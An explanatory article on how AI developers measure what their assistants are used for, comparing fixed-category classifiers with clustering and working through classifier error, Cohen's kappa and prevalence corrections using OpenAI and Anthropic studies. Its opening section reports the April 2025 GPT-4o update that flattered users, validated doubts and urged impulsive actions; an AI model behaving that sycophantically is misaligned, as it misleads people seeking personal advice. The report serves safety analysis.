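# Fixed categories and open-ended discovery for finding new uses of AI systems

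## Why developers need to know what their systems are used for

People can type almost anything into a general-purpose AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, so the companies that run these products learn what people use them for largely after release. Usage analysis is the work of finding this out. Analysts study a system's traffic, which is the conversations or requests it receives from users, to identify its uses. A use is a purpose for which people use the system, such as checking a symptom or translating a landlord's letter.

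Developers can learn what their systems are used for in two ways. They can write a list of categories in advance and have a model sort conversations into it, which shows how common each category is. Or they can have software group similar conversations without a list and then examine the groups, which can reveal a use nobody thought to list. Companies have commercial reasons to do either. There is also a less obvious safety reason, which starts with how developers decide that a system is fit to release.

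### Safety assessments depend on expected uses

A judgement that a system is safe enough always applies to a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety case, a format long familiar in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". It has to state the conditions under which the argument holds, including assumptions about how people will use the system. If people then use the system in other ways, the argument may still be sound for the uses it covered, but it does not cover the new ones.

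How much developers need to know about use depends on what they claim about the system. Buhl and colleagues expect many of the most capable systems to be deployed in open settings, where large numbers of users do whatever they like. They sketch an argument that a system could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. A newly popular use weakens that argument only a little. It weakens a claim like "the assistant gives sound answers to the questions people bring it" much more, because somebody had to choose which questions to test and may not have included the new ones.

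Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) write in *Clio*, a paper on Anthropic's tool for analysing usage, that standard test sets and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) "can only test for issues we think to look for". Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which gathered practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found that developers run most pre-release evaluations in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. One participant in their workshops wanted to know whether children, doctors or offices were using a system, since that "changes the stakes". For example, the same question about a drug dose can carry different risks when a twelve-year-old asks it than when a doctor does.

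In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), no launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also said one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery matters much more when someone is deciding whether to leave a marriage than when they are formatting a spreadsheet.

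Better usage data might not have stopped that release. Some expert testers had already told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, and the company went ahead because its other tests, including a trial with a small number of users, looked good. But a team that knew how much personal advice its users were seeking would have had a strong reason to test for sycophancy.

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models who sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice commit to reporting material changes in how their models are used. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. Signatories file a report with the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The report describes how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it, explains the assumptions behind those expectations, and names the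 foreseeable conditions under which the provider's safety justification would no longer hold. A material change in the model's use is one of the listed grounds for revising the report, and signatories also commit to monitoring after release. A provider can hardly keep these commitments without some way of noticing that use has changed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission scheduled its enforcement of the underlying law to begin on 2 August 2026.

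The same person's use changes over time, so what people do in their first week is an incomplete guide to what they will do later. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* covers a 0.1% sample of users who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, they were sending 50% more messages a day and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. The doubling is a little less striking than it sounds, because a running total of tasks tried can only go up.

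### Why nobody can simply read the traffic

ChatGPT receives too many messages for staff to read them all. By mid-2025 people were sending it about 2.5 billion a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If each reader spent ten seconds on a message and worked an eight-hour day, reading one day's messages would take roughly 870,000 people. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users at the time. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to the company's own count, reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

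Reading a random sample is much more feasible, and it works well for common uses. At one minute per conversation, one person can read a thousand in about two working days. Sampling works less well for uses that make up a small share of traffic but still account for a large number of conversations. A use that makes up 0.5% of traffic will contribute around five conversations to that thousand. The reader will come across them hours apart, among conversations about recipes and broken code, perhaps in several languages, and may well not connect them. To get a few thousand examples of the same use, the reader would need about a million conversations, which would take more than eight years of full-time work at the same pace.

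Users also bring sensitive matters to chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 47.0% of the ChatGPT users surveyed had asked for health and wellness advice, 35.3% for help with personal finances, 26.7% for mental health support and 12.7% for legal guidance. These are shares of people, so they include someone who asked only one legal question in a year, and the share of conversations about law could be far smaller. For privacy, the share of people matters more. Removing names offers only limited protection when the message itself describes the person who sent it.

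Tamkin and colleagues point out that reviewing conversations is also repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material. They add that outsiders know even less than the companies do, partly because providers are under pressure not to share usage data, which would reveal their customers to competitors. The practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted also raised the privacy problem, along with the cost of keeping people in the loop as a system spreads and the difficulty that what is worth monitoring differs from one use to the next.

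So developers hand most of the reading to software, often another language model, and people look at totals, summaries or small samples. This gets around the problem of volume and eases the other two. But everything the developer believes about use then depends on software that makes mistakes, and the field's vocabulary exists largely to describe those mistakes.

### The court-papers example

In a hypothetical case, a provider draws a random sample of 1,000,000 conversations from its assistant's traffic. It has a list of 24 categories, including one for whatever fits nowhere else. The provider does not know that in 0.5% of conversations, or about 5,000 in the sample, users now ask the assistant to interpret court papers. A tenant pastes in an eviction summons and asks what it means and how long she has to answer. A father asks what a custody order lets him do at Christmas. The provider's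 pre-release tests included no court documents, so nobody there knows how often the assistant gets a deadline wrong, and a tenant who misses her deadline may lose her home without a hearing.

The list of 24 is a taxonomy, a set of categories with written definitions that the provider fixes before anyone labels the traffic. One entry might read "health: questions about symptoms, treatment or fitness". The categories in real taxonomies can be broad. OpenAI's taxonomy, from a study of ChatGPT conversations it published in 2025, also has 24 topics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) observes that a category such as "Seeking Information" includes symptoms, celebrity trivia and legal clarifications. Court papers could easily go unnoticed in a category that broad.

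A classifier is a model that assigns each conversation to one or more categories of a taxonomy. It might label a question about a rash "health". Prevalence is the true share of traffic that belongs to a category. Court papers in the example have a prevalence of 0.5%.

Clustering groups conversations by similarity, with no categories given in advance. Software usually measures similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Embeddings are built so that texts with similar meanings are close together. For example, "what does this summons mean?" should be closer to "explain this letter from the county court" than to "fix my Python loop". Clustering the provider's sample might put several thousand questions about summonses and court orders into one group, which a person could then look at and name.

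The remaining terms describe how well a classifier works. Suppose people carefully read 1,000 conversations and find that 100 are about health. The provider then runs its classifier on the same conversations and compares the results.

| | About health | Not about health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "health" | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Any other label | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

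Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of a category's members that the classifier labels as members. Here it labeled 90 of the 100 health conversations correctly, so its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of non-members that it correctly leaves out, which is 855 of 900, or 95%. Precision is the share of conversations with a given label that belong to that category. Of the 135 conversations labeled "health", 90 were about health, so precision is about 67%.

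Precision and sensitivity are easy to confuse, but they matter for different purposes. A provider that wants to check the quality of health advice needs precision, because a third of the conversations this classifier labels as health are about something else. If the provider is worried about missing people in trouble, sensitivity matters more. If it only wants to know the rate of health conversations, it can't rely on the raw count, because the classifier labeled 135 conversations as health when only 100 were, which gives a rate of 13.5% instead of 10%.

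A provider can measure sensitivity, specificity and precision only for categories its classifier has. This provider's classifier has no label for court papers, so the provider cannot report any of the three for them.

### Three questions about use

"What are people using it for?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Classifiers are well suited to measuring how common a known use is. To measure what share of conversations concern health, for example, a provider needs a written definition of health, a classifier that applies it to a random sample, and a comparison with human judgement to find the classifier's mistakes. OpenAI publishes regularly updated figures of this general kind, from a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026 on accounts that individuals manage.

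A classifier can also show whether a known use has grown, but this is harder because the provider has to measure twice in the same way. If the provider rewrites the definition of "health" in March, or switches to a newer model as its classifier, part of any difference between February and April comes from that change. The provider also has to decide whether growth means a larger share of conversations or a larger number of them. A use can fall from 1% to 0.8% of conversations while the number of those conversations rises by a fifth, if total traffic grows by half.

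Clustering can find uses that are on no list, because nobody has to name the use first. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) mentions dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and crossword hints among the perhaps surprising uses that the company's clustering tool found. A use that is on no list may still be old. For example, users may have been bringing the provider's system court papers for a year. To find out, someone would have to define that use and search older traffic for it. Court papers would then be a known use, and the question would again be whether that use is growing.

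Confusing the questions leads to two mistakes. Suppose that most of the court-papers conversations are placed in a general category for seeking information, and that this category rises by half a percentage point. An analyst who takes this as growth in a familiar use will report that people are looking things up a little more, which is true of the category but leaves out the tenants. The opposite mistake is to see steady rates in 24 categories and conclude that nothing new has happened. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who ran OpenAI's taxonomy and a clustering method on the same conversations, warn that a taxonomy built for a global product will more readily capture the uses its designers anticipated. The invented provider could measure its health rate to a tenth of a percentage point every month and still not know about the court-papers conversations.

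## How a classifier sorts traffic into fixed categories

OpenAI has described its own classifiers in unusual detail, including the wording of most of the prompts, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025). This is the study behind the 24 topics mentioned earlier. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella later used the same main title for their own paper.

### From a million conversations to seven groups

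Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. The sample covered only the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro). It excluded users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, gave their age as under 18, or were not logged in. It also excluded deleted conversations, closed accounts, and accounts banned by OpenAI.

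Those exclusions are reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but they limit what a safety team can do with the figures. The sample contains no self-declared minors and nobody OpenAI had already banned for misuse. The weights described in the paper correct for each day's traffic but do not seem to correct for conversation length, so a conversation of two messages would count as much as one of two hundred, although the paper presents its results as shares of messages.

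Before classification, an internal language model called Privacy Filter removes personal information. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then receives the chosen message and the ten messages before it, each cut to 5,000 characters. The earlier messages provide context, since many messages mean little alone. In the paper's invented example, a user types only "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers. The research team saw only the labels and read none of the messages.

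The topic prompt lists 24 categories, and the model has to choose the single one that matches the capability the user clearly wants. If a conversation contains several requests, the model has to choose the category that best fits the last message it was given. Most categories have a one-line definition and about five sample requests, some of them in French or Spanish. OpenAI's README for its Signals data, a public series that continues the study, reproduces the prompt in full. The researchers then combined the 24 categories into seven groups.

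| Group | Categories in the group | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | tutoring or teaching; instructions for everyday tasks; brainstorming; health, exercise and personal care | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | editing or critiquing the user's text; personal writing; translation; arguments and summaries; fiction | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking Information | specific information; products to buy; cooking and recipes | 14% | 24% |
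| Technical Help | calculation; data analysis; programming | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | creating images; analysing images; other media | 2% | 7% |
| Self-Expression | small talk; relationships and personal reflection; games and role play | – | – |
| Other/Unknown | questions about the model; other; unclear | – | – |

Self-Expression and Other/Unknown made up the rest, roughly 11% in July 2025. Among individual categories, tutoring or teaching accounted for 10.2% of messages over the whole period, programming for 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. At June 2025 volume, that last share comes to about 50 million messages a day.

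Four other classifiers ran on the same data. One labelled messages by whether they were likely to be part of somebody's job. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of work messages fell from 47% to 27%, while their number rose from 213 million a day to 716 million. Another sorted messages by what the user wanted back: 49% were "asking" for information or advice, 40% were "doing", meaning the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% were "expressing", which covered everything else. A third checked the user's next message for signs that the answer had pleased or annoyed them.

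The most detailed list came from O*NET, a database of what jobs involve, supported by the US Department of Labor. It has 332 "intermediate work activities", such as "Diagnose system or equipment problems", and the researchers added an option for ambiguous messages to make 333. They then grouped the results into O*NET's 41 broader activities. Three of these, all about finding, interpreting or recording information, accounted for 45.2% of messages. The researchers applied the list to every message, whether or not it related to a job. One worked example in the prompt classifies the query "french revolution causes" as researching historical or social issues, so a pupil's homework gets a label meant for people who do research for a living.

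### The latest figures

The regularly updated figures mentioned earlier are in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which the company updated on 26 October 2026. According to the README, the first release applied the paper's prompts to 100,000 messages a month from adults' accounts, and OpenAI added a little random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

Practical guidance now leads with 28.1% of ChatGPT requests, and writing has dropped from 34% to 21% since July 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). The same article lists "coding help" at 4.6%. OpenAI's first release gave only the seven groups, so this figure probably covers all of Technical Help, including calculation and data analysis. Seeking information accounts for about one message in five, level with writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Work has fallen from 51.6% of requests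 to 32.2% (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). That 32.2% and the paper's 27% belong to different series, so the difference between them doesn't show that work use has recovered.

The work-activity data has grown the most. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduced figures for 165 activities in nearly 100 countries. Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026) reports that making decisions is the most common work use in the United States, at 21.6% of work requests, and that giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

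With 100,000 messages sampled a month, random sampling error moves a share near 21% by only about a quarter of a percentage point in either direction. The classifier's labeling errors matter much more, and a larger sample doesn't reduce their rate.

### How far people and models agree

Chatterji and colleagues tested their prompts by comparing the model's labels with people's. The study's privacy rules kept people from reading ChatGPT traffic, so the test used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with another company's chatbot whose users had agreed to share them. The test therefore does not show whether the classifiers do as well on ChatGPT's own traffic. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that people who choose an unusual interface like WildChat's tend to be more technical than most.

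The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items that people and the classifier label the same way. It can be very misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In the earlier example, people found 100 health conversations among 1,000. A useless classifier that never applies the "health" label would agree with them 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

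κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The health classifier agreed with people on 945 of 1,000 conversations, or 94.5%. It labelled 13.5% of conversations "health", and people labelled 10%. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "health" 1.35% of the time and on "not health" 77.85% of the time, for a total of 79.2%. So κ is (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792), or about 0.74, compared with exactly 0 for the useless classifier.

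A lower agreement rate can come with a higher κ. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two authors read 300 WildChat conversations and judged whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, partly completed it or not completed it. They agreed with each other on 62% of labels, but κ was only 0.25, which implies that they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. One of them agreed with the model on only 52% of labels, but κ was slightly higher, at 0.29. The authors had picked equal numbers of conversations with each of the model's three labels, which kept chance agreement with the model to about a third.

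The agreement figures in circulation for OpenAI's classifiers come from *What the Methodology Really Tells Us*, a post on the blog Thoughtful Technologist. For a sample of 149 WildChat conversations, it gives κ of 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for whether the user was satisfied. The post describes these figures as agreement between the human annotators, so they reflect the categories rather than the model's accuracy. When people who have read the same definitions often choose different topics, many messages have no single right answer, and no model can agree closely with two people who disagree with each other. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, writing that "we never directly observe the ground truth" because the labels concern what users intended. They describe the model's labels as the best guess a person would make, and report that these guesses correlate highly with people's.

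A κ of 0.13 is close to chance agreement, so the human labels are very weak evidence of whether the satisfaction classifier works. The team also compared the classifier with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is a better test because users know whether they were satisfied.

The post calls 149 conversations a tiny sample. It is tolerable for estimating overall raw agreement, with a margin of about eight percentage points either way, but far too small to measure how well the classifier recognises any one category. Even if the conversations were spread evenly over 24 categories, each category would have about six.

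Later studies compare models with people on similar tasks. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) compared a model's topic labels with those of two annotators on 100 prompts from people seeking advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had one author label 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers.

| What the label describes | Number of labels | κ between two people | κ between model and person | Source |
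|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of an advice-seeking prompt | 7 | 0.72 | about 0.61 | *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* |
| Topic of an advice-seeking prompt | 25 | 0.70 | 0.55 and 0.57 | *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* |
| Whether the task was completed | 3 | 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.12 | *Adopt ≠ Adapt* |
| Work, coursework or personal | 3 | one reader only | 0.82 | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 3, plus "other" | one reader only | 0.55 | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella |

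The models' labels match people's fairly closely where people agree with each other, and the kind of question seems to matter more than the number of labels. The text usually makes clear whether a conversation is schoolwork, but not whether somebody is "expressing". People who describe their troubles to ChatGPT nearly always ask for something as well. In the 194 conversations, the "expressing" label had a sensitivity of 0.78 but a precision of only 0.35, so the reader disagreed with about two-thirds of the model's "expressing" labels.

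Not every developer reports κ. When Anthropic validated the classifiers for a 2025 study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations, it revised its definitions and prompts until the model and human labellers agreed on more than 80% of WildChat examples. That standard is respectable when labels are evenly spread but weak for a rare category, as the classifier that never answers "health" shows.

### Choices in writing the labels

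A developer who writes a taxonomy has to decide whether a conversation can have more than one label. In his newsletter Forklightning, David Deming, who co-wrote the OpenAI study, describes its 24 topics as mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so every message gets exactly one. The shares then add up to 100%, which makes them easy to chart. But one share can grow only if others shrink, and anything secondary in a message goes uncounted. More is lost because OpenAI's list mixes subjects, such as "cooking", with operations on a text, such as "translation". A message that asks for a translation of a hospital letter fits both "translation" and "health", but the model can assign only one, so the health share leaves out some messages about health.

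By contrast, *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, allowed more than one category per conversation. It used GPT-4 to assign task categories to 5,000 WildChat conversations. Under this method, the hospital letter would count under both headings, so the categories' shares can add up to more than 100%.

Another choice is whether to label single messages or whole conversations. Deming explains that some people keep all their ChatGPT use in one long conversation that jumps between topics, so a single label for it would mean little, while single messages often lack context. As a compromise, the study labelled one message and showed the model the ten before it. The Thoughtful Technologist post objects that the classifier will call a whole work conversation personal if it ends with "thanks", a result its author got with an invented example. The objection is only partly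 right, because the study labelled a randomly chosen message, which is rarely the final one, and applied the label to that message alone. But a "thanks" in the middle of a work conversation is still part of work, and if the classifier often misses this, the work share will be too low.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave each conversation one topic, based on its first five exchanges, to keep costs down. They would therefore classify a conversation that starts with a recipe and turns to the user's divorce in the sixth exchange as cooking. Their totals were still close to OpenAI's, with 28.8% for practical guidance, 22.0% for seeking information and 21.5% for writing. But they studied different people over a different period, so the match is only mild evidence that the unit of classification makes little difference for large groups.

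The breadth of the categories affects the results even more visibly. Practical guidance is the biggest use of ChatGPT when OpenAI sorts conversations into seven groups, but according to Deming, specific information is the biggest when it uses 24 categories. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* sorts conversations from an opt-in panel of Americans into 28 subjects, and the largest is health and medicine, with one conversation in ten. The panel also differs from OpenAI's sample, but much of the disagreement comes from how each team defined its categories. OpenAI's groups put health under the same heading as tutoring and gift ideas.

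Narrow categories are more useful to someone looking for a particular use, and in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* they were only modestly harder to apply. The annotators' raw agreement fell from 76% with 7 topics to 73% with 25. The model's agreement with each annotator fell slightly more, to about 60%. The prompts all came from people seeking advice, so the result may not carry over to general traffic.

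Finally, the developer decides whether to include a residual category and how readily the model should use it. OpenAI's topic list has two. "Unclear" is for messages whose purpose the model cannot work out, and "other" is for clear requests that fit nowhere else. But OpenAI's prompt tells the model that "other" "should be pretty rare", which discourages using it as a default and also pushes borderline messages into named categories. The work-activity prompt is stricter, since the only alternative to its 332 activities is an answer for unclear or ambiguous messages.

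A residual category can also have a name that doesn't identify it as one. OpenAI defines "expressing" as whatever is neither asking nor doing, although the word suggests feelings. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella redefined it as sharing emotions, statements or reflections and added a separate "other" category.

### "Medical", "cyber" and "minors" are different kinds of label

Safety teams often want to know how much of their traffic is medical, how much concerns cyberattacks and how much comes from children. These categories describe different things, so a classifier needs different evidence for each.

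"Medical" is a topic, so a person who reads a message can usually tell whether it is about health, and two people can compare their answers. The difficulty is mostly in defining the category. OpenAI's nearest category covers "physical health, fitness routines, beauty tips, or self-care practices", and its five sample requests concern eyebrows, losing weight, oily skin, cardio fitness and stress. None mentions a symptom of illness or a medicine. A team testing the safety of medical advice would get many skincare requests from this label, so it would need a narrower definition.

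A "cyber" tag describes what the user wants the system to do, and sometimes why. OpenAI's public taxonomy has no such category, so a request for code that breaks into a login page would probably be classed as programming, as would a request to centre a button. A developer could define the tag by capability, so that it covers any request for code that exploits a security flaw, and people could check the tag against the text. If the tag is meant to identify attackers, the text is often not enough. A security tester and an attacker can send the same request to scan a server for weaknesses, and the difference is whether the server's owner agreed. The relevant clues may be spread over many messages or conversations, so one message with the ten before it is a poor unit to classify. OpenAI's "asking, doing or expressing" classifier, which the company calls a measure of intent, does not help either,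 because it records what kind of answer a user wants but not the motive.

The category "minors" describes the person using the system. In OpenAI's Signals data, age comes from what users declare rather than from a classifier that reads messages, and the age figures exclude anyone who declared an age under 18 or none at all. A thirteen-year-old who claimed to be twenty therefore counts as an adult. Reading the messages would help only to a limited extent, since a question about fractions may come from a child, a parent or a teacher. Human annotators can't determine the user's age either, because they can't see who is typing. Two annotators could agree perfectly on which messages sound like a child's, with a κ of 1, and both be wrong about the users. To validate an age classifier, a developer needs accounts whose owners' ages it knows from another source, and it has to judge each account as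 a whole.

A message can also fit more than one of the three labels. A fourteen-year-old's question about her epilepsy medicine belongs under both "medical" and "minors", and a taxonomy that allows one label per message would lose one of the two facts that make her question sensitive. A separate yes-or-no classifier for each label avoids this. OpenAI's study similarly runs its topic, work and intent classifiers on the same message.

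## From labels to rates with known error

The share of conversations that a classifier gives a label usually differs from the category's prevalence. In the earlier example, the classifier labelled 13.5% of conversations "health" when 10% were, because it wrongly labelled 45 and missed 10. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, these errors cancel only if a third of all conversations are about health. Below that, the labelled share is too high, increasingly so as the category gets rarer.

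*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested what happens when analysts treat a model's predictions as correct. On a series of real estimation tasks, the resulting intervals missed the true value every time. A provider needs a calibrated rate, which is an estimate of prevalence that corrects for the classifier's measured errors and comes with an interval. The correct label here is the one a careful human reader would give, so a calibrated rate is only as meaningful as the human labels. If two readers often disagree about a category (a low κ), no correction will fix the disagreement.

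### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for medical screening in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that label text in place of people.

Let p be the prevalence and q the labelled share. Labels come from two places. Members of the category make up p of the traffic, and the classifier labels a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Non-members make up 1 − p, and the classifier wrongly labels a fraction equal to 1 − specificity. So:

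q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives:

q = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the health classifier, that is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.085 / 0.85, which is 10%. The answer is exact because all the numbers came from the same 1,000 conversations. If the provider then runs the classifier on a million new conversations and it labels 14.2% of them, the corrected estimate is about 10.8%.

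The numerator subtracts the labels that the classifier would produce if nobody asked about health. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that labels at random. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator by a factor of about 1.2 when J is 0.85 and 10 when J is 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

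Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimated from a limited number of human labels, so the interval around a corrected rate has to include their uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this. It used a model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a hand-labelled set, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 other pairs. The researchers then resampled the papers, drew new values of sensitivity and specificity from the range those small counts allow, and recalculated the corrected rate. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

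A model that wrongly labels 3 of 94 non-members will label about 3.2% of pairs even if none are similar. When the labelled share falls below that, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which the researchers replaced with zero. This is reasonable for a single estimate but biases the average of many upward. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) simulated the same correction for antibody tests and found that it overestimated prevalence when at most 5% of people had antibodies and specificity was 95% or lower, mostly because negative values were replaced with zero. The intervals can also be too narrow. At a prevalence of 1% and a specificity of 99%, the 95% intervals contained the true value in only 90% or 91% of simulations.

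### A category with a prevalence of 0.2%

Safety teams often care about categories much rarer than health. Suppose the provider wants to know how often users threaten to hurt somebody, and that they do so in 0.2% of conversations. Its classifier for threats has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.995, which sounds excellent. In the sample of a million conversations, it would produce these results:

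| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "threat" | 1,800 | 4,990 | 6,790 |
| No label | 200 | 993,010 | 993,210 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The labelled share is 0.68%, more than three times the prevalence. Precision is about 27%, so nearly three in four conversations labelled as threats contain no threat.

The Rogan-Gladen correction turns 0.68% back into 0.2% if the error rates are right. If the provider measured specificity as 0.995 but it is really 0.994, the classifier labels 0.78% of conversations and the corrected estimate is 0.31%. If specificity is really 0.996, the corrected estimate is 0.09%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity therefore changes this estimate by about half in either direction, though it would hardly affect the estimate for health.

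Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the estimate would drop only to 0.18%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that an error in sensitivity changes the result by the same proportion at any prevalence, while the relative effect of false positives is proportional to their rate divided by the prevalence. Halving the prevalence therefore doubles the relative error from false positives.

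To know specificity to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, the provider needs this many human-labelled non-members:

1.96² × 0.995 × 0.005 / 0.001² ≈ 19,000

Reading them at a minute each would take one person about 40 working days and would only produce an estimate between 0.09% and 0.31%. Published validation sets are far smaller. OpenAI's topic classifier was compared with people on 149 conversations, according to the Thoughtful Technologist post, and the study of AI reviewers had 94 non-members. Even if a classifier made no false positives on 149 non-members, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 2%, ten times the prevalence of threats.

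Reading a random 1,000 of the 6,790 labelled conversations takes less work and measures precision to within about three percentage points. Multiplying that precision by the labelled share shows that the classifier has found real threats in about 0.16% to 0.20% of conversations. This is a fairly firm minimum for the prevalence, which is enough for many decisions. The threats the classifier missed are harder to estimate, because they occur in only about one in every 5,000 unlabelled conversations. If people read 5,000 of those and found no threats, missed threats could still add as much as 0.06 percentage points to the prevalence.

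### OpenAI's rates for mental-health conversations

The clearest published example of rates this low is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October 2025.

| What the conversation indicates | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

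ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so even 0.15% of them is about a million people. The rows overlap because one message can indicate more than one problem. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis. It warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect rates this low, and that its estimates may "change materially" as its definitions, its methods and users' behaviour change. It also says that precision trades off against recall, so it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

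It gives the same rate, one in 10,000, for messages that suggest psychosis or mania. At that rate, a classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about ten messages for every real case. For most of its flags to be right, its false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.01%. To confirm that, the classifier would have to make no errors on about 30,000 messages that people had labelled as suggesting neither.

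Rates per user are harder still to estimate, because the classifier can make a mistake on any of a user's messages. According to Chatterji and colleagues, users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 per user. If one labelled message were enough to count a user, a false-positive rate of 0.01% per message would wrongly count about 0.26% of users every week, well above any of the rates in the table. So OpenAI's system must either make far fewer errors than that or apply some further check before it counts a user. The post gives no error rates or intervals, so outsiders can't tell how much of each figure is false positives or how many cases the system missed.

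The October 2025 figures still appear to be the latest. In a 2026 post about recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI describes work on risks that become clear only over time and says signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. A classifier that judges messages one at a time would tend to miss such cases, so some of the rates could be too low.

### What the "Expressing" figures imply

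Errors can also considerably change the estimated rates of common categories. In the ChatGPT histories that people in four countries donated to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, the share of conversations labelled "Expressing" grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth. That share can be corrected using the precision of 0.35 and sensitivity of 0.78 from their 194 hand-labelled conversations.

With precision instead of specificity, the correction is even simpler. The members that the classifier found are equal to the labelled share times precision, and also to the prevalence times sensitivity. So:

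prevalence = labelled share × precision / sensitivity = 20% × 0.35 / 0.78 ≈ 9%

By this estimate, the number of expressive conversations is less than half the number labeled expressive. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella themselves call the raw share a "noisy upper bound".

The 9% is very uncertain. The published precision, recall and accuracy suggest that the classifier labeled about 20 of the 194 conversations as expressive and was right on 7 of them, while the human reader found 9 expressive conversations in all. With counts that small, sampling error alone gives a range of about 5% to 16%.

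The calculation also assumes that precision was the same in the hand-labelled sample as in the traffic where a fifth of conversations had the label. If about 20 of the 194 in the hand-labelled sample got the label, its share there was only about 10%. Precision normally rises as a category becomes more common, because there are more real members to find and fewer non-members to mislabel. If sensitivity and specificity stayed constant, rather than precision, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives about 18%, which is close to the raw figure.

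I'd expect the truth to depend on what kind of conversation grew.

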